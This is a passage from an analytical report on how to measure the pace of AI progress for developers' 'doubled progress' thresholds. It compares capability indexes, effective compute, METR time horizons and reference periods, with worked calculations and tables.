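| Measure of progress | "AI aggregate capabilities", with no test named | A "generational" improvement, such as o1 to o3 | "AI progress", undefined |
| Reference period | No dates; the higher of the expected rate and the fastest extended rate without significant AI contributions | 2024 | "Historical rates", with no dates |
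| Whose models count | Not stated | Not stated; the example uses OpenAI's own | Not stated |
| Pace multiple | 2 | 5 | "Substantially", with no number |
| How long it must last | No minimum; the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration | "Several months" | Not stated |
| Cause | Automated research is a plausible cause of a substantial part | The model causes the improvement | Use of the model to accelerate AI development |

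## Choosing a measure of AI progress

None of the three thresholds specifies how to measure progress, so anyone applying them can choose a capability index, effective compute, the time horizon or a count of model generations. The choice is hard because a claim that the pace has doubled compares two amounts of progress, often made by models that took different tests. A measure that only ranks models can't support such a claim because it doesn't show how far apart they are.

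### Capability indexes

A single benchmark can track progress for only a short period. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. To compare models across many years, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. It adapts a method that exam designers use to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI publishes an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

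In this method, each AI model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. Together they give the score to expect:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's steepness determines how fast scores rise with ability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steepness of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a steepness of 0.08, it needs about 35 more points.

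Researchers observe only the scores, so they have to infer each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness. A computer starts with guesses for all of these, calculates the scores they imply, and adjusts the guesses together until the implied scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

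The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit, so both can be chosen freely, as they were for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Epoch AI sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. An extra point raises a benchmark score near 50% by about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. But a pace multiple is a ratio of gains, so it doesn't depend on the zero or the unit.

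The index suits a threshold because it spans years, outsiders can recompute it from public data, and no single test decides the result. Its main weakness is that one number can't describe every ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reported a similar imbalance. Adding coding tests would therefore raise Anthropic's models relative to others, and would make the company's progress look faster if its newest models had improved most at coding. Even splitting one benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight.

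Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses the same statistical model with different benchmarks. When Anthropic introduced it in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the fit covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks and models link the internal data to the public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores. Outsiders also can't recompute AECI scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd relays a best guess that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks (in which a model works through many steps by itself), while mathematics has more influence at the top of the ECI.

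Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have raised or lowered the new model's score. Most of the benchmarks it used were also too easy to measure the model precisely. In July 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. Anthropic reruns the whole fit for each report, so older models' scores also change.

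*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by AB Statistical Consulting, reports that Anthropic at first set the wrong Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, because it had released two models with that name. The mistake was harmless for measuring pace, because moving an anchor changes the scale's zero or unit, which affects every score but not the ratio of one gain to another.

### Effective compute

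Effective compute depends on tests too, because researchers need a measure of capability to estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues used the equation C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

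The result is very sensitive to k. The estimated efficiency gain is about 4-fold a year with the value from Meta's LLaMA 2 models and about 20-fold with the value from LLaMA 3.1. If training compute grows 3-fold a year, the reference rate is 12-fold or 60-fold a year, and doubling the pace requires 144-fold or 3,600-fold growth a year.

The pace multiple, however, doesn't depend on the value of k. Under the equation, a gain in ability of ΔC is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by e^(ΔC/k), and doubling the yearly gain squares that factor, whatever k is. Uncertainty about k therefore affects a threshold set as a fixed amount of growth, like Anthropic's 1,000-fold in 2024, but not one set as a multiple of a past rate. This holds only if k stays constant, and Ho and colleagues warn that new methods could change it.

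If k is constant, effective compute gives the same pace multiple as the index it is based on. Its advantage is that developers, who know how much training compute they used, can estimate how much of a gain came from chips and how much from better methods.

### The time horizon

The time horizon expresses ability in human working time, which makes it easier to interpret than index points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research. They left out failed attempts and, if several people completed a task, took the geometric mean of their times.

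They then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon and α is again the steepness. Suppose a model has a time horizon of four hours and a steepness of 1. It succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. The curve is the same as the ECI's, except that it uses the logarithm of human time instead of an inferred difficulty.

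One of the main authors later described the method's limits in a note for METR. The horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace, not how long it can work alone. It varies widely between fields and was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. The error bars are wide. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

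Some errors matter less for a pace multiple than for a single horizon. If every human time were 25% too long, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the number of doublings between models would stay the same. Errors that grow with task length are more serious. Suppose the measured horizon doubles from one hour to two in the first year, then doubles twice to reach eight hours in the second. If the tasks rated at eight hours really take four, the horizon doubled only once in each year, and progress did not speed up. METR acknowledged in its note that most of the longer tasks had estimated times instead of measured ones, so it could have misjudged the acceleration in 2025.

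A shortage of long tasks also limits the measure. AB Statistical Consulting used Claude Mythos Preview's AECI score to predict a time horizon of about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's set took 30 hours and very few took more than 16. New tasks can extend the range and also change the measured pace of progress. The post *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that METR estimated much faster progress after it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

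### Model generations

Counting model generations requires no statistics, and it can include improvements that benchmarks don't measure. But developers decide when a model gets a new name, and the amount of improvement from one name to the next varies. The table compares the improvement between some of OpenAI's models, using ability scores that Ho and colleagues calculated in 2025.

| Step | Gain in ability | Compared with o1 to o3 |
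|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.7 times |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 0.51 | 2.2 times |
| o1 to o3 | 0.23 | 1 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 0.14 | 0.6 times |

OpenAI's example of a generational improvement, from o1 to o3, was a gain of about 5 or 6 points on today's ECI scale. If a threshold defined a generation as a fixed number of these points, the ECI would be the actual measure of progress.

### The scale problem

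Saying that progress has doubled requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress. Suppose the world's best models take the same test at the start of each of four years. The test has a difficulty of 130 and a steepness of 0.1, so the ECI formula can convert their scores into index points.

| Start of | Test score | Gain | Index | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50% | | 130 | |
| Year 2 | 73% | 23 points | 140 | 10 points |
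| Year 3 | 88% | 15 points | 150 | 10 points |
| Year 4 | 98% | 10 points | 170 | 20 points |

The index and the test rank the same models in the same order, but in the last year progress doubled on the index and slowed on the test.

Few people would measure pace in raw percentages, because no model can score more than 100%. The time horizon has no ceiling, but its pace also depends on the scale used. If it doubles every year, from one hour to two, four and eight, progress is steady when measured in doublings, but the number of hours gained doubles each year. A threshold of doubled progress would therefore be met every year if progress is measured in hours, but never if it is measured in doublings.

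Researchers usually measure AI progress in doublings of the time horizon, and measuring it in minutes added leads to odd conclusions. For example, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. That one update added 426 minutes, which by this measure is more than all earlier AI progress combined.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon.

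### Reading progress off the historical curve

One way to avoid choosing a scale is to convert progress into time. Suppose a company that trails the world's best models raises its best score from 50% to 88% in one year. In the table, the leading models took two years to make the same gain, so the company made two years of progress in one, a pace multiple of 2. On the index, the gain is from 130 to 150, but the leading models still took two years to make it. Any rescaling that keeps the models in order changes their scores but not their dates, so the pace multiple stays the same.

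The method is imprecise where the historical curve is flat. In Epoch AI's frontier scores, GPT-4 (March 2023) has 126.2 points and Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) has 126.5. An error of a third of a point could therefore move a date by almost a year, and the 90% interval for GPT-4 is much wider than that, from about 121 to 130.

It also works only within the range that the curve has already covered. Suppose the world's best model next reaches 180 on the index, or 99.3% on the test. No earlier model got that far, so one has to extend the curve. The step from 170 to 180 counts as six months of progress if one assumes the latest yearly gain on the index, 20 points, but about six weeks if one assumes the latest yearly gain on the test, 10 percentage points. The choice of scale therefore matters again for the leading developers, whose acceleration is the main reason for having such thresholds.

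Claude Mythos Preview is a real example. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, the company's best scores had risen by about 13.6 AECI points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend line. Those 5.8 points would take about five months at the old rate. Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6, so if Opus 4.6 was on the line, Anthropic made roughly seven months of progress in two. Todd estimated about six. All these estimates assume that the trend stays linear above the highest score of any earlier Anthropic model. Todd also noted that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so it may have been catching up with its competitors.

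### The argument that capability has no natural scale

Some critics doubt that any scale of general capability has meaningful steps. In *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, Vaintrob (2026) compared benchmark scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, which stretches some parts and shrinks others. Combining many benchmarks may not help, because they share biases. Vaintrob suggested that twenty benchmarks with the same trend might provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones.

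Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extended the argument to the ECI and the time horizon. The spacing of ECI scores comes from assuming an S-shaped curve with the same shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the data show only the order of the models. Lewis accepted that a different curve would change the overall picture only slightly, and considered changes in the tests a bigger problem. People design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and they concentrate on mathematics, coding and reasoning, where the new reasoning models were especially strong. Part of the acceleration that both measures show in 2024 could therefore come from changes in the tests.

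The evidence on that acceleration is mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, but not in an index based on WeirdML. This fits Lewis's explanation. It also fits Epoch AI's explanation that developers had not focused their training on tasks like WeirdML's, where a model gets five attempts and no outside tools.

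One reply is to use units that mean something outside the test. Vaintrob was more comfortable with time horizons for this reason. Lewis answered that human times may also grow exponentially with difficulty, in which case an hour is not a constant unit of capability either. The *ADELE technical blog* proposes defining a set of ability scales in advance instead of inferring them from scores, though someone still has to decide how far apart the levels are.

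The best reply is that a sudden change of pace is visible on any smooth scale. Rescaling stretches or shrinks progress by almost the same factor just before and just after the change, which leaves the ratio between the two rates nearly intact. In the table, the index starts to rise twice as fast at the start of Year 3. If it rises steadily within each year, the test score's rate of increase also doubles at that point, from about 10.5 to 21 percentage points a year. The slowdown in the test score appears only over the full year, as the models approach 100%.

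This reply doesn't help with a gradual acceleration, which can still show up on one scale and not on another. Even a sudden acceleration is hard to observe when new models arrive months apart and their scores have wide error bars. And if the tests change at the same time as the pace, as Lewis suspects happened in 2024, the change in tests can itself bend the measured trend. A company can reduce this risk by choosing its benchmarks before the period it wants to judge and reporting the result with and without any tests it adds later.

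## Estimating how fast AI progressed in the past

Researchers estimate past AI progress either from inputs (the computing power and methods used to build models) or from outputs (what the finished models can do). The input estimates are usually single long-run averages, and part of the total is little more than a guess. The output estimates measure capability more directly, and most of them show that progress has been about twice as fast since 2024 as it was before. If a company sets its threshold at double the older rate, the threshold will therefore be close to the rate at which AI has already been progressing for two years.

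### Training compute

Training compute is the best-measured input. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that it has grown 5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020 (90% interval 4-fold to 6-fold), doubling every 5.2 months. An earlier Epoch AI study recommended a figure of 4-fold to 5-fold a year, and before that the group found growth of about 4-fold a year for notable models of all kinds from 2010 to 2022.

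Costs provide a rough check. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two implies that training compute grows about 5-fold a year.

Anthropic's 2024 estimate used 4.2-fold, near the bottom of the current interval. Using 5-fold instead, with the other two factors unchanged, would raise the company's old threshold from about 1,200-fold to about 1,800-fold growth in a year.

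Growth at this speed may not last. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Individual companies can outpace the market for a while. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. But companies also buy compute to serve customers, so their spending can't be used as a measure of training compute.

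### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to estimate, because researchers have to infer it from models that differ in both size and methods. Anthropic's figure of 2.8-fold a year matches the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is equivalent to efficiency growing 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

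Combined with 5-fold annual growth in training compute, the central estimate gives 14-fold annual growth in effective compute, with a range of 9-fold to 26-fold. Two years of growth in one year could therefore mean that effective compute grows by about 80-fold to 700-fold.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) cast doubt on the idea that algorithmic efficiency has a single growth rate. The researchers started from an estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The important innovations they tested on small models accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold, and other innovations described in the literature contributed a further factor of less than 10. Most of the remaining gain came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows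 with the amount of compute, so it barely shows up in small experiments. After including this effect, the researchers could explain a 6,930-fold gain at the frontier.

A 6,930-fold gain over eleven years amounts to about 2.2-fold a year. For small models, the gain was less than 100-fold, or at most 1.5-fold a year. The reference rate therefore depends on model size. Part of the efficiency gain also appeared only because compute was growing, which weakens the usual method of multiplying compute by efficiency. If a chip shortage slowed the growth of compute, efficiency gains would probably slow too.

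The same question applies to forecasts of automated research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that if much algorithmic progress depends on scale, progress might be much slower for a company that could not keep increasing its training compute. METR did not find any foreseeable bottleneck at Anthropic, which Davidson counted as evidence against this.

The benchmark-based scores of Ho and colleagues imply yearly gains of 4-fold or 20-fold, higher than the estimates from text prediction. One likely reason is that benchmark scores also reflect changes developers make to a model after its main training run.

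### Why post-training gains are the weakest part

Post-training includes better prompting and tools, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Anthropic informally estimated a factor of 3 a year for these improvements but gave no uncertainty range. More data would not fully remove the uncertainty, because it is unclear what the factor should include.

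Some of the gain comes from extra compute. A model that reasons for longer before answering uses more compute on each question, and reinforcement learning uses more compute in training. Attributing the higher scores to better methods while also counting the extra training compute counts part of the progress twice. Multiplying a benchmark-based estimate of efficiency by a separate factor for post-training also double-counts, because developers run benchmarks on models after post-training.

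The size of the gain also varies by task. Training a model to reason helps far more in mathematics than in many other kinds of work, so a gain of a factor of 3 on one set of tests might be a factor of 10 or 1.2 on another.

The gains also don't arrive at a steady rate. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a model's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%, so a developer can do it quickly and cheaply. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of the total, another tenfold increase requires 5.5 times as much compute overall. *METR Time Horizons* used this kind of argument to predict in early 2026 that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The average rate over several years can therefore be a poor predictor of the next year's rate.

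### METR's doubling times

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using 228 tasks instead of 170, and kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. The estimated doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, but recent progress looked faster.

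| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

For models since 2023, METR's interval for the doubling time on the new tasks is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to between 10.7-fold and 4.8-fold growth a year. METR gave no interval for models since 2024. The often-quoted doubling time of three and a half months comes from *METR Time Horizons*, which drew on two trends with doubling times of about four months and about three months. This figure is between METR's two recent estimates and corresponds to almost 11-fold growth a year.

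The new tasks made the measured trend faster by lowering METR's estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Taking the reference rate from the old tasks and the current rate from the new ones would give a pace multiple of almost 1.3 for the same years, so both rates need to come from the same version of the test.

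The estimate also depends on the start date. On the new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, the November 2023 version 3.6 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, 320 minutes. The horizon doubled every 151 days from the March version to Opus 4.5 and every 116 days from the November version, so leaving out the eight months when it barely grew makes the estimated rate 30% faster.

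In March 2026, METR (2026) fixed a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about 20%, with less effect on older ones. The correction makes little difference to doubling times estimated over a long period. The horizon doubled more than six times between late 2023 and late 2025, and cutting the final horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, so the doubling time lengthens by only about 5%.

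Estimates for single models are much less certain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7 when METR left out the publicly available tasks. METR considered the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in either direction. The human times also contain considerable noise. By METR's analysis, 80% of researchers' estimates of task length are within a factor of 4 of the true value. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

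ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much the trend is affected by uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

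Another problem is that a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are 10-fold increases. The best models passed through this range between late 2023 and early 2025, so some of the fast growth of 2024 probably overstates progress. This cannot explain the growth in 2025, when the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, a doubling every 113 days, because longer tasks are steadily harder in that range.

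METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because so few of the test tasks are long. Claude Mythos Preview had passed 16 hours by May 2026. Researchers can still use time horizons to estimate a reference rate of progress for earlier years, but they need longer tasks to measure the current rate and compare the two.

### The slopes of the Epoch Capabilities Index

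Epoch AI has published two accounts of how the pace of its index changed. In the earlier one, it extended the data back to December 2021 and looked for a single break in the trend. It found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It applied the same method to METR's series and found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, which it dated to October 2024.

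In the later account, Epoch AI separated reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, from the rest. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since then, while the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. The new pace is 1.9 times the old one by the first method and 2.3 times by the second.

The old rate is the less certain of the two. In the Epoch AI data behind the earlier analysis, the index rose by about 7 points in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by less than 1 point the next year. The interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, so the first year's gain could have been far larger or close to zero. Epoch AI advises caution with all scores from before 2023.

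The slopes also leave out the jump between the two groups. o1-mini scored 6.6 points above the best earlier model when it appeared, which is about a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Because of that jump, progress during 2024 was faster than either slope suggests. From Claude 3 Opus in February to o1 in December, the best score rose by 16 points, or about 20 points a year. A company that used those ten months as its reference period would have to reach 40 points a year to double the pace, compared with 16 if it used the 8-point rate from before April 2024.

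### Whether the past had one rate or several

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* is the most thorough attempt to settle whether AI progress has sped up. It compares eight possible trend shapes on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and a WeirdML index.

| Trend shape | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant throughout |
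| Two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models and another for the rest, possibly with a jump between them |
| A line with at most one break | Constant, or constant until some date and then constant at a new rate |
| Five kinds of curve | Always rising, from very gradually to without limit by a particular date |

A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, even if the extra bends only follow noise. Epoch AI therefore judged each shape by its forecasts. For the ECI, it first fitted every shape to data up to June 2024 and measured how far the forecasts were from the actual scores over the next six months. It then repeated this, adding one observation at a time, until it reached the end of the data. It chose the shape with the smallest average error.

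Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI also ran the comparison on daily values filled in between releases. It then removed observations, one at a time or in blocks, to see whether a different shape would come out best. It counted any shape that did better than the original best shape in at least 5% of these reruns as one of the best.

Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit the data best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line fit best on WeirdML, but that data included only about a year of models from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with any confidence.

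The evidence against a single constant rate is therefore strong, at least in mathematics and programming. Developers have concentrated on these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much in fields where answers are harder to check.

Revenue is a cruder measure, but it doesn't depend on tests. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. On a logarithmic scale, growth was about a third faster in 2025. Revenue also depends on sales, prices and the supply of chips, and much of the increase came from Anthropic.

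It is clearer that the pace of AI progress changed in 2024 than why it changed. Several possible causes appeared within months of each other: models began to write out their reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning, and they let models use more compute on each answer. Epoch AI's comparison can't separate these causes. Training compute is a weaker candidate, because a single growth rate describes it reasonably well since 2020.

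The timing of the speedup doesn't perfectly match the arrival of reasoning models either. Epoch AI first dated the break to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Non-reasoning models also seem to have sped up. Their best score was nearly flat in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then rose by 11 points in the next year, up to GPT-4.5. Errors in GPT-4's score may exaggerate this contrast, but fitting a single line with a slope of 6 hides it completely. Reinforcement learning could have improved some of these models before any model reasoned at length.

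Estimates of the timing have also shifted as the tests changed. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of the time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. On those figures, most of the acceleration came in 2025. Ho and colleagues cautioned that their method tests for a single break, while a real acceleration might be gradual.

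The threshold depends on whether the rate of progress changed in a single step or gradually. If it changed in a step, the rate since late 2024 has been a constant 14 points a year, and doubling it would require 28 points a year. If it changed gradually, 14 is only an average. The rate could, for example, have climbed from 10 to 18 points a year, in which case doubling the latest rate would require 36.

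The data are consistent with several growth curves. Epoch AI found that several curves forecast nearly as well as the two lines, so it could not pin down a growth rate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reached a similar conclusion from METR's newer data. Assuming steady growth, it estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), in line with METR's 131 days, but accelerating curves fitted equally well. The curves differ mainly in their forecasts. The time horizon would reach one month in September 2028 with steady growth, and ten months earlier with one of the accelerating curves.

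The ECI scores up to June 2026 are just as ambiguous. The best score rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and again from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which looks like a constant rate. But if the first period starts with o1, three months after o1-mini, its rate falls to 11.5 points a year, and the record looks like a gentle acceleration. Neither starting point shows any sign of the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expected, at least by mid-2026.

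### Reference rates for later calculations

A pace multiple of 2 squares the yearly factors in this table and doubles the index points. The ranges do not include uncertainty about whether a measure captures the right kind of progress.

| Measure | Period | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 4 to 6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, from text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
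| Algorithmic efficiency, from benchmarks | Up to 2025 | No single estimate | 4 to 20, depending on the assumed effect of compute |
| Post-training gains | 2018–2024 | 3-fold | Informal estimate, no range |
| Effective compute without post-training (5 × 2.8) | Mixed | 14-fold | 9 to 26, from efficiency alone |
| Time horizon | 2019–2025 | 3.6-fold | 3.1 to 4.8 |
| Time horizon | 2023–2025 | 6.9-fold | 4.8 to 10.7 |
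| Time horizon | 2024–2025 | 17-fold | None published |
| ECI, all models | December 2021 to April 2024 | 8 points | Very uncertain before 2023 |
| ECI, all models | From April 2024 | 15 points | None published |
| ECI, non-reasoning models | March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 points | None published |
| ECI, reasoning models | From September 2024 | 14 points | None published |

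## Choosing the reference period

Whether AI progress has doubled in speed depends on the past period used for comparison. Suppose a developer's effective compute grows 100-fold in a year. Relative to Anthropic's 2024 estimate of 35-fold annual growth, the pace multiple is log 100 / log 35, or about 1.3. Relative to the 9-fold year in Anthropic's later example, it is log 100 / log 9, or about 2.1. The developer therefore crosses a threshold of doubled progress only if the 9-fold year is the reference.

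Part of that difference comes from the method rather than the period, since only the 35-fold estimate counts post-training gains separately. The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) show the effect of the period more clearly, because researchers can measure early and late years in the same way.

### One pace against several pasts

METR originally estimated that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Twice that pace is a doubling every three and a half months, or 10.8-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that models released since 2024 have improved at about that rate. If a company had based its threshold on the 2019–2024 trend, progress would have reached the required pace by 2025.

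AI was probably doing too little of the research then to have caused the change. According to a guess in the same post, models with six-month time horizons would be enough to roughly double the speed of research inside AI companies. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of a little over five hours. If the company ties its threshold to the later trend instead, the time horizon has to grow 116-fold a year to meet it, doubling about every 53 days.

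The table repeats the calculation with METR's revised doubling times and with the ECI's slopes. The last column compares recent progress (a doubling every 89 days for the time horizon and 15 points a year for the ECI) with each reference rate.

| Measure | Reference period | Reference rate per year | Rate needed to double it | Pace multiple of recent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2019–2025 | 3.6-fold | 13-fold | 2.2 |
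| Time horizon | 2023–2025 | 6.9-fold | 48-fold | 1.5 |
| Time horizon | 2024–2025 | 17-fold | about 290-fold | 1.0 |
| ECI, non-reasoning models | March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 points | 12 points | 2.5 |
| ECI, all models | December 2021 to April 2024 | 8 points | 16 points | 1.9 |
| ECI, reasoning models | From September 2024 | 14 points | 28 points | 1.1 |
| ECI, all models | From April 2024 | 15 points | 30 points | 1.0 |
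| ECI, all models | February to December 2024 | 20 points | 40 points | 0.75 |

On both measures, the pace since 2024 is about double the older pace, so a threshold based on the older period is already met or nearly met. Whether it is already met on the ECI depends on whether the old rate was 6 or 8 points a year, and the data from before 2023 are too poor to settle that.

The effect of a reference period also depends on which company's models set the rate. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, though the data are sparse. Suppose two companies' models each went from gaining 8 points a year to gaining 16, one in September 2024 and the other in October 2025. If the reference period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, the first company's reference rate is about 13.5 points a year and its pace multiple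 is 1.2. The second company's reference rate is 8 points a year and its pace multiple is 2.

METR used the same period when it assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its internal index had grown 1.9 times as fast since that period as during it. If nostalgebraist is right, using the same dates for OpenAI would give a lower multiple for a similar acceleration, because most of OpenAI's speed-up happened within the reference period.

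### A fixed or a moving period

A fixed period, such as 2024, which OpenAI uses, gives the same reference rate every year, while a moving period, such as the previous two years, shifts forward each year. In this invented example, the yearly gain on a capability index rises by half each year.

| Year | Points gained | Pace multiple against Year 1 | Pace multiple against the previous two years |
|---|---|---|---|
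| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | |
| 2 | 15 | 1.5 | |
| 3 | 22.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 50.6 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

The company crosses a threshold of doubled progress in Year 3 with the fixed period but never with the moving one, even when its models improve five times as fast as in Year 1. The acceleration raises the moving period's reference rate along with the current rate, so the company would cross the threshold only if its yearly gain rose by at least 62% every year.

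A moving period has advantages. With a fixed period, old models become hard to compare with new ones, because the tests that could measure a model from 2018 are far too easy for today's models. A fixed threshold also becomes less informative once progress has passed it for ordinary reasons. If the rate of progress doubles once and then holds steady, a company with a fixed period will exceed its threshold every year from then on, even though its safety teams may have long since grown to match the faster pace.

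If the rate of progress doubles and stays there, a two-year moving reference period gives a multiple of 1 two years later, even if safety work has not caught up. For a threshold meant to detect acceleration, this is a worse fault than a fixed period becoming out of date. A company can deal with an ageing fixed period by choosing a new one on an announced date and publishing the multiple against both for a while.

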